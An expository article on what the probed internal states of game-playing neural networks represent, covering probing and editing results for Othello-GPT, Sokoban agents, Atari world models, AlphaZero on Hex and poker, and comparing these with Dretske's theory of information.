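# What do the probed states of game-playing networks represent? Dretske, Millikan, success semantics and Dennett compared

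## What a probe shows, and what a theory of content has to add

A mental representation is an internal state, like a pattern of firing in a brain, that is about something, such as a predator or the way home. A theory of content is an account of what makes such a state about one thing and not another. Philosophers developed the main theories in the late twentieth century, mostly with animals and people in mind. Game-playing neural networks are a newer kind of case, because researchers can record everything inside them and change any part. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the game from the network's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, they often write that the network "represents" the fact.

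Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that people in machine learning usually use "representation" to mean an internal encoding that a model can operate on, and that this loose sense serves engineering well. Philosophers usually require a representation to track some feature of the world and also to play the right kind of role in the system. A probing result can therefore be enough for engineering purposes without settling whether the probed state is a representation in the philosophers' sense.

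### How a network plays a game

A game-playing network is a long series of arithmetic operations. The program first turns the position, or the list of moves so far, into numbers. The first layer multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. This produces a new list of numbers, which goes to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible move, and the program either plays the highest-scoring move or draws one at random, favouring high scores.

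An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. It has eight layers, and each activation holds 512 numbers. Once training ends, the weights stay the same from game to game, while activations last only for the current computation. When Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether a network represents the world, they are asking about its activations.

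Some of these networks are agents, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lays out further terms for describing them. An agent acts on an environment, which then returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the mapping from its observations to its actions.

### Three training signals

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve a chosen quantity, called the training signal. This signal differs a good deal between game-playing networks.

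Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase its reward, summed over an episode. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent loses one point at every time step, so the shortest path earns the highest total. The reward doesn't identify which turn was right. The updates make an action more likely when more reward than usual followed it, and less likely when less did. If the reward arrives only at the end, the algorithm also has to assign credit to individual steps. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trains agents on small puzzles that give a reward of 1 or 0 after the last step, and one of the schemes compared credits every step with the final result.

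Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move in Othello games. Its input is a transcript of the moves so far, and its output is a probability for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Each training update raises the probability of the move that came next, whether or not that move helped the player win. Li and colleagues trained one version on millions of games made of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to learn, so the best a network can do is spread its probability over the legal moves.

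The third kind of signal comes from search. AlphaZero, the chess, shogi and Go program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, has a network with two outputs: a vector **p** of move probabilities and a number *v*, which estimates the result of the game. Before each move a search procedure plays out many simulated continuations, guided by **p** and *v*, and returns improved move probabilities **π**. The program picks its move from **π**, plays the game to the end against itself and records the outcome *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Training then lowers the quantity

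*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last keeps the weights θ small. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the new games are slightly better than those already in the training data because search improves on the network's unaided choices. The targets therefore improve along with the network.

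AlphaZero thus learns to win indirectly. Its network learns to forecast results and imitate a search, which favours moves with better forecasts. A reward-trained agent has no such intermediate target, and Othello-GPT is not trained to win at all. This difference matters for content because, on some of the theories below, what a state means depends on why it arose.

### Reading activations and editing them

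To build a probe, researchers choose a fact, such as whether a given square is empty. They run the trained network over many games and save, for each position, the activation at one layer and the true answer. They train the probe, a classifier, on part of this collection and test it on the rest, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as a function *f* from an input *x* to an output, the activation at layer *l* as *f*ₗ(*x*), and the probe as a function *g* from *f*ₗ(*x*) to the property of interest.

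The simplest version is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For each possible answer *k*, it multiplies each number in the activation by the matching weight in a list *w*ₖ and adds up the products. It then gives the answer with the highest total. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The paper's smallest probes read 32 numbers and choose among five answers, so they have only 160 weights.

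A raw score means little without a baseline. Someone who always answered "empty" about an Othello square would be right roughly 53 per cent of the time. Allchin therefore reports what fraction of the available headroom a probe recovers:

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

Here the majority rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A recovery of 0 means the probe does no better than that, and 1 means it is always right. An Othello probe with 90 per cent accuracy would have a recovery of about 0.79. Bush and colleagues also train a second probe on the raw observation, to find out how much of the first probe's success is due to the network and how much a probe could achieve without it.

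A good score shows that a classifier of that kind can recover the fact from the activation, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov observes that the probe is trained separately from the network, and that the probe's training does not reveal whether the information matters to the network's output. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an extreme case in which Othello-GPT's activations hold only the list of past moves, and the probe has learned the rules of Othello during its training. The probe could then compute the whole board even though the network had never done so.

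An intervention gets at use directly. Researchers stop the computation partway, change the activation, let the remaining layers run and look at what comes out. With a linear probe in hand the edit can be a single addition, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*ₖ

In this formula *x* is the activation, *w*ₖ is the probe's direction for the answer the researchers want, and α sets how far they move the activation in that direction. They might change the probe's answer for one square from "opponent's disc" to "own disc". That change on the board would alter which moves are legal, so they can predict which moves the network should favour if it uses that part of its activation as information about the square.

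Probing relates a state to the facts behind it, and intervening relates the state to the behaviour it produces. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction when they order the meanings of "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy from permissive to strict. On the most permissive meaning, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter meaning requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could exploit, and researchers often take success with a linear probe as a sign of such a format. The strictest meaning requires that the state actually have effects downstream, and the most direct evidence of those effects comes from an intervention.

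### What a theory of content must deliver

Passing both tests does not settle what a state means. Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a direction in a network's activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, and so determines what would make it correct or incorrect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for using the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input. Probes and interventions are good at locating vehicles, but a theory of content has to explain what those vehicles represent.

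A theory of content must specify which states represent anything at all. Baker and colleagues remark that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Most philosophers want to count fewer states as representations.

A theory of content must also specify what each of those states represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. The correlations alone do not favour any of these as what the cell's response represents.

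A theory of content must also allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The person's state is directed at the paper but has the content *cat*, and this mismatch makes it a mistake. Indication alone does not allow for such mistakes. If smoke in a forest means fire, in the sense in which effects mean their causes, then there is a fire, whereas a thought that there is a fire may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* draws the same contrast between spots that mean measles and a sentence meaning that someone has measles. Many philosophers hold that a state that could not be wrong would not be a representation.

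Four theories try to meet these demands.

On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that P only if, given background conditions, the state makes P certain. On his later account, such a state becomes a representation when learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

Ruth Millikan starts from selection and distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. In David Papineau's example in *Teleosemantics* (2016), one monkey gives a call and another responds to it. On her account, the content of a representation is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to do the job for which selection favoured it.

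Success semantics goes back to a suggestion by Frank Ramsey. On this theory, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it produces, given the agent's desires, would achieve their goals.

Daniel Dennett starts with the whole system. On his view, it has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has the ones it rationally ought to have. Those beliefs are part of a real pattern in its behaviour, a regularity that lets us describe the behaviour more briefly than by listing it item by item. They need not match internal states one for one.

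### The lamp-and-coin agent

Real networks are too complicated for a first comparison of these theories, so it helps to start with an imaginary agent about which every relevant fact is known. The agent faces two doors, left and right. A coin lies behind one of them, half the time on the left and half on the right. A lamp lights up over one door, and the agent observes the lamp but never the coin. It opens one door, receives a reward of 1 if the coin is there and 0 if not, and the episode ends. During training, the lamp lights up over the coin's door in 95 per cent of episodes. In the other 5 per cent, the coin is behind the left and right doors equally often.

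Training on reward has left the agent with an internal state S that is active exactly when the lamp is on the left. S makes the agent go left when it is active, and the agent goes right when it is inactive. Episodes then fall into four kinds.

| Lamp | Coin | Share of episodes | State S | Door opened | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 47.5% | active | left | 1 |
| left | right | 2.5% | active | left | 0 |
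| right | right | 47.5% | inactive | right | 1 |
| right | left | 2.5% | inactive | right | 0 |

Following the lamp earns 0.95 per episode on average, against 0.5 for choosing at random, and no policy open to this agent does better.

A probe that reads S identifies the lamp's position with 100 per cent accuracy and the coin's with 95 per cent. Against a majority rate of one half, the recovery is 1 for the lamp and 0.9 for the coin. S carries one bit about the lamp and about 0.71 bits about the coin. The lamp's higher score does not establish that S means *the lamp is on the left*, because a probe for which door the agent is about to open also scores 100 per cent. Moreover, the reward came from the coin. If the lamp had indicated the coin's position correctly only half the time, the reward would not have led training to connect S with going left.

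Intervening on S does not settle what it means. If researchers switch S on while the lamp is on the right, the agent goes left. We would expect this whether S means that the lamp is on the left, means that the coin is on the left, or is simply an instruction to go left.

The readings do differ on what counts as an error. In one episode out of forty, the lamp is on the left and the coin is on the right. S is active, and the agent opens the left door and finds nothing. If S means *the coin is on the left*, S was false. If it means *the lamp is on the left*, S was true, and the agent lost only because the lamp was over the wrong door. If S is an instruction, the agent carried it out, and S was neither true nor false. Given all the facts about the agent's wiring, training and behaviour, what does S mean?

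## What has been found inside game-playing networks

The lamp-and-coin agent has one internal state, and a table of four rows covers all its episodes. Real networks compute hundreds or thousands of numbers at each layer, so researchers have to find the interesting states before asking what they represent. Games suit this work because a program can calculate the true position at every move and check a probe's predictions against it.

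### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't show directly who holds which square, and one has to replay the game, flipping discs along the way, to find out.

Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million random games and another on roughly 112,000 championship games. The first version's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions and the second's in 5.17 per cent, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether memorised games explained these results, they trained a further version without any game that opened on square C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate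 was 0.02 per cent on games that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A probe with one nonlinear layer was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the seventh of the network's eight layers, compared with 26.2 per cent on the untrained network. This comparison bears on the worry that the probe itself replays the game, since even an untrained network passes along some information about the moves.

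Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing its activations. They chose a position and a square, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. The edits worked best when made at the fourth layer and again at every later layer, because later layers partly undid a single change.

They scored the result by counting errors. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten highest-scoring moves and counted each legal move missing from the list and each illegal move on it, so one wrong move counts as two errors. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, or about one wrong move in every seventeen positions. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

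Li and colleagues also used edits to map which squares affected a given move. In the version trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the version trained on championship games, as one might expect of a network that learned to predict expert play.

### Mine and theirs

Linear probes had failed with discs labelled black or white. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe was then right 90.9 per cent of the time at the first layer they tested and 99.6 per cent at the best one, compared with at most 75 per cent under the old labels.

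Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of theirs, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is then black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, but a nonlinear probe can compute it. Whether the new labels also change what the state represents is a question for the theories of content.

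The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network reached only about 35 per cent accuracy, which is worse than always answering "empty". A stronger baseline, which gives the most common answer for each square at each move number, reaches 61.8 per cent. Using that figure as the majority rate gives a recovery of about 0.35 for the black/white labels and 0.99 for mine/theirs.

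Adding a probe direction at each layer to change a disc's owner reduced the errors in the network's moves from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc from the board and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Some of the other results complicate the picture of a single internal board that the network consults before each move:

- The "empty" direction is close to the opposite of what the first layer writes when a move appears in the list, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.) In Othello an occupied square never becomes empty again, so "empty" and "not yet played" coincide everywhere except on the four squares that start out full.
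- A linear probe can also tell which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.
- From about the thirtieth move onward, the correct legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules suffice late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, however, leaving 0.11 errors.

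Other researchers have repeated the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies of 90.8 to 99.5 per cent with the mine/theirs labels and some success even with a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the tests to other language models.

### One network, two sets of rules

An Othello transcript determines a single correct board only because the rules are fixed. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested how a single network predicts moves in two games with different rules. One variant, NoMidFlip, is ordinary Othello except that only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third, Iago, keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

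Chawla and colleagues trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on one or two types of game, using 20 million games of each type. On a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction, every network scored above 0.98. They then trained linear probes on each game. In a network trained on two games, editing the network's representation of one game's board with a probe direction learned from the other game worked nearly as well as using a direction learned from the same game.

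The directions for ordinary Othello had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those for NoMidFlip and about 0.67 with those for DelFlank. Their similarity with the Iago directions was 0.03, no better than chance, but a single rotation of the whole set raised it to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gives about 0.68. The network had thus arranged the Othello and Iago boards alike, even though they had no square names in common.

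Many lists of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For these lists, the best prediction weights the moves legal on each board by how probable each game is given the list. Chawla and colleagues found that the directions for the two games are nearly the same on squares where the boards usually agree, and diverge on squares where they often differ. They also found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers carrying information about which game is being played.

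Editing this group of components changed which rules the network followed. Before the edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Pushing the components one way raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1 per cent. The same kind of edit to a neighbouring component made no difference.

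DelFlank produced a different result. Its games soon include moves that are illegal in ordinary Othello, so a long list that is legal in both almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate at the fifth layer, while the DelFlank probe was only 67 per cent accurate. Editing at the second layer in the direction of DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 per cent. These figures come from one training run per network, so it is hard to say how much they would vary between runs.

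### A more compact probe

A linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each pairing of 64 squares with three labels. Nothing in the probe reflects the fact that "C3 is mine" and "C3 is empty" concern the same square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector **r**ₛ for each square *s* and one vector **f**꜀ for each label *c*. It turns the activation into a table of numbers **B** and scores each pairing as

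score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀

This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent of the linear probe's parameters. The linear probe, compressed to about that size by a standard method, reached only 85 per cent, so the new probe's accuracy at that size depends on treating squares and labels separately. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

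The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explain 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions, the distances explained 24 per cent.

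Their probe recovers nearly the same directions as the linear probe, so two quite different descriptions of the vehicle fit the same activations and support the same edits. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and labels as separate parts.

### Sokoban agents trained by reward

Unlike Othello-GPT, a Sokoban agent learns from the results of its own moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

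Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent that later researchers probed. It has no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure. Its network keeps a memory in the form of a grid laid out like the puzzle, and the best version passes the grid through three layers three times before each move. The reward scheme is

- +10 for completing the level
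- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- −0.01 for every time step.

An agent that places all four boxes in 50 steps, without removing any from a target, collects 4 + 10 − 0.5 = 13.5 points. The scheme does not refer to routes or plans. The network also estimates how much reward it will collect, and its updates depend on how the actual total compares with this estimate. After a billion steps the agent solved 99 per cent of the ordinary test levels. It solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait a few steps before its first move.

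Bush and colleagues trained an agent of this kind. For each square, they probed the agent for the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Both are facts about the future that depend on the agent's own behaviour, so the researchers could label a position only after watching the rest of the episode.

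Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes with macro F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and weights each possible answer equally. Probes on the agent's memory did much better than probes on the raw observation. Probes that read a three-by-three patch of the memory did only slightly better than probes that read a single square, so the information about a square is mostly at the matching position in the memory. Scores also rose while the agent waited before its first move, as expected if extra time improves a plan.

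For the edits, they designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the direction for "never" along the short route, together with the direction that pointed into the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route, and repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
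|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely between vectors. A change of route alone is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the difference in success between the two kinds of edit is more informative.

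Harder puzzles gave a more mixed result. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent with a penalty of 0.1 per step instead of 0.01 and tested it on difficult levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 and could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Edits made with this probe had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if it could send the box in at least one alternative direction that did not immediately ruin the level.

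The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but edits using it worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent on the more generous count. A probe for which box the agent would move next scored about the same, at 74.2, and edits using it worked in 5.5 per cent of cases. Evidently, a fact can be easy to read from a network even when editing along the matching direction gives little control over behaviour.

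The low figure for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the success rates of over 90 per cent in Bush and colleagues' levels, but the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues built levels with two workable routes and edited several squares at once, repeating the edit as the agent moved. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square in levels where most detours are bad, and they suspect that the unedited squares still carried contradictory information.

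In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the agent's memory by hand instead of using probes. The memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. They found that 59 of these, which they call "path channels", track future movement. In a typical one, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will get pushed to the right. Wiping the path channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because the two groups differ in size, they also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

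Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases. The rate was lower for the agent channels, at 53.2 per cent, partly because these affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The network builds its plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which leaves room for another path.

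### Simulators of Atari games

A probe can also find facts about a game in a network that does not play it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. A world model is a network that learns to simulate an environment so that a separate agent can practise in the simulation. Both models learn by predicting what the screen will show next. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that follow, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Neither has a policy for choosing actions, so an edit can change only its predictions.

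Zhang probed them for the ball's position, the paddle's position and the score in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Zhang measured each probe by *R*², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Breakout, linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
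|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

We learn little about either network from the near-perfect result for the paddle, because the same probe does as well on raw pixels. We learn more from the ball, which a linear probe can locate fairly well from the networks' activations but not from the pixels, even though it too is on the screen. In IRIS, most of this improvement comes from the first stage, which compresses the frame and already reaches 0.83 for horizontal position. In Pong, which is visually simpler, both networks reached at least 0.95 for the ball.

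Zhang intervened on IRIS by pushing its fifth-layer activations along a probe direction by varying amounts, and measured how far the predicted symbols moved from the original prediction. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change at about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. At the largest push, the paddle direction had about sixteen times the effect of the ball directions.

Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions. But the evidence is weaker than in Othello, because the measure captures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball in the predicted frame moved to where the edit should have put it. The random vectors in the Sokoban experiments suggest that a larger push in an arbitrary direction might well change the prediction more too.

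### AlphaZero on Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, took another approach to the link between probes and behaviour. They tested whether a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex on a nine-by-nine board could use a pattern in play. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. Players learn to recognise useful patterns, the simplest of which is the bridge, where two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player fills the other and the pieces still connect.

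Lovering and colleagues chose nine such patterns and generated 2,500 boards for each, with and without the pattern. They trained linear probes to detect whether the pattern was present, then trained a second set of probes on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. They scored the probes by the difference in accuracy between the two sets, which they call selectivity.

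The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern, on which the program would win if it answered the opponent's moves as the pattern requires and lose otherwise. Both kinds of test were run on 21 saved stages of training.

By the end of training, the probe results mostly matched the program's play. The program could use all the helpful patterns to win, and the probes generally detected them with high selectivity. The probes were worse at detecting dead cells, which are empty cells that can no longer affect who wins, and the program still wasted moves on them in 25 per cent of the tests. AlphaZero's training signal helps to explain this. If a game is already won, a wasted move leaves the result at +1, so the forecasts that guide the search do little to steer it away from such moves.

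The two kinds of test gave conflicting results in two cases. One involved ladders, which are patterns that run along the edge of the board. The program learned to play ladders correctly, and probes found them easily. But probes on shuffled boards found them easily too, perhaps because an edge pattern has few possible positions. Selectivity was therefore low, even though the program could clearly use these patterns.

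Play improved about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy did. The full program also began passing the tests before its network could pass them without search. Lovering and colleagues infer that search discovers a pattern first and that the network learns it later, as it is trained to imitate the search. Their results suggest that a program can behave as though it recognises a pattern before a linear probe can find the pattern in its network.

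They did not edit the activations. They also point out that the tests for different patterns all require the program to stop an opponent who is about to win, so passing one does not show which internal state was responsible.

### Poker and hidden cards

In Othello and Hex, the input fully determines the probed fact. Poker is closer to the lamp-and-coin agent, whose reward depends on something it can't observe. In Texas Hold'em, each player combines two private cards with cards face up on the table, and whether a hand wins depends partly on the other players' private cards.

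Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a network of 87 million parameters on more than two million simulated six-player hands. They removed some entries from each record, and the network learned to fill in the gaps. Like Othello-GPT, it learned from transcripts and never received a reward for winning.

They probed for two facts. The first was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, which follows from the player's own cards and the ones on the table. A linear probe identified the rank correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and a nonlinear one about 98 per cent.

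The second was equity, the chance that a hand will win, estimated by simulation. For this test the record showed only the first player's private cards. A nonlinear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the true equity, accounting for about a third of its variation. The information was strongest in the early layers and faded in the later ones.

Equity is not itself a hidden card. It is an average over all the cards that the opponents might hold. Kamel and colleagues describe the ideal summary of a player's evidence as a belief state, which gives each possible full state of the game *s* a probability *b*(*s*) in light of the record so far. The probability of any later event *F*, such as winning the hand, is then

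Pr(*F*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *v*(*s*)

where *v*(*s*) is the probability of *F* if the true state is *s*. Because this is a weighted sum, a linear probe could read equity from any network that stored the belief state directly in its activations. The probe that reached 0.59 was nonlinear, so the result falls short of showing that the network stores its information in that form.

The network's tracking of equity also has a simpler explanation. The simulated players based their bets partly on estimates of equity, so a state that tracks it would help to fill in a missing bet. Kamel and colleagues did not decode the opponents' cards and report no results from edits and no comparison with an untrained network.

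### The systems compared

The fourth column of this table shows how each probed fact relates to the network's input. Some facts are explicit in the input, some can be calculated from it, and some depend on things it leaves out.

| System | Training signal | Fact decoded | Is the fact already in the input? | Did an edit change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Prediction of the next move | Whether each square is mine, theirs or empty | Follows from the list of moves | Yes: errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 |
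| MetaOthello networks | Prediction of the next move in two games | The board, and which game is in progress | Follows from the moves once the rules are known; the moves may leave the game open | Yes, for both facts |
| Sokoban agents | Reward | Future moves of the agent and pushes of the boxes | No: it depends on what the agent goes on to do | Yes for boxes; for the agent's own moves, strongly in designed levels and weakly in hard ones |
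| IRIS and DIAMOND | Prediction of the next frame | Positions of ball and paddle, and the score | Yes, on the screen | IRIS's predictions changed, in an unmeasured direction; neither network has a policy |
| AlphaZero on Hex | Search-derived move probabilities and game results | Presence of patterns such as bridges | Yes, as an arrangement of pieces | No edits |
| Poker transformer | Prediction of missing entries | Rank of a hand, and its chance of winning | Rank follows from the visible cards; the chance of winning also requires assumptions about hidden ones | No edits |

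## Dretske: carrying information, and being recruited as an indicator

A probe's score measures how closely an internal state correlates with a fact about the game. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on such correlations. His book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines what it means for a state to carry information and treats belief as a product of learning. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) adds that the state must have gained control of behaviour because of what it indicates. The two accounts lead to different conclusions about game-playing networks.

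### Why Dretske asked for certainty

Dretske thought of information as something objective, which was in the world before there were minds to read it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it through conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* exactly when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading, given *k*, makes this certain. The second condition rules out facts that *k* alone makes certain. In Othello, a state that indicates "C3 is mine" also carries the information that C3 is black, but only to a receiver that already has the information that it is black's turn.

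The connection must also be lawful. If your phone rings whenever your neighbour's does, but only by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other. Since nothing can make a falsehood certain, false information is not a kind of information on this definition, just as, in Dretske's comparison, a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

One problem with requiring a probability of only 90 per cent is that a state could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. It could carry the information that C3 is mine and the information that D3 is mine, each at 91 per cent, while the probability that both are mine could be as low as 82 per cent. This happens with real probes. If a probe is right 99.6 per cent of the time on each Othello square, and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about 77 per cent of the time.

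Dretske also wanted information to survive copying. His xerox principle says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A threshold of 90 per cent would break this principle, because two links that each meet the threshold can form a chain that falls below it. His last reason concerns knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from the mix alone that the ball is red, so Dretske concludes that you don't have the information that it is.

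Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this standard made the theory inapplicable to the real world. People in a law office can have information about where a lawyer is travelling without knowing the lawyer's exact location. Geiger counters miss some particles and register others that were never there, yet experiments with them are informative. Against the xerox principle, he replied that information decays as it passes along a chain, and that people expect this and allow for it.

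Suppes seems right about how people ordinarily use the word. But lowering the threshold makes it harder for a theory of content to pick out which piece of information a state represents. Even under the strict definition, a signal carries many pieces of information, since any signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. A looser definition lets the same signal carry even more.

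Dretske answered the worry that nothing is ever certain by treating some background facts as fixed, which he called channel conditions. For example, a voltmeter's spring could weaken, but engineers ignore that possibility when they calculate what the needle conveys about the voltage, much as we ignore the air in a refrigerator when we call it empty. For Othello-GPT, the channel conditions would presumably include working hardware, unchanged weights and legal games.

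### Converting a probe's score into bits

Take a fact with two equally likely answers, so that a person who has not looked faces one bit of uncertainty. Suppose a probe reads the fact correctly 98 per cent of the time. The average uncertainty left after hearing the probe's answer is at most

H(0.02) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

The probe's answer therefore carries at least 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits. The probe computes its answer from the activation alone, so the activation carries at least as much, and a better probe might show that it carries more. For the best mine/theirs/empty probe on Othello-GPT, which is 99.6 per cent accurate, a similar calculation gives at most about 0.04 bits of remaining uncertainty per square.

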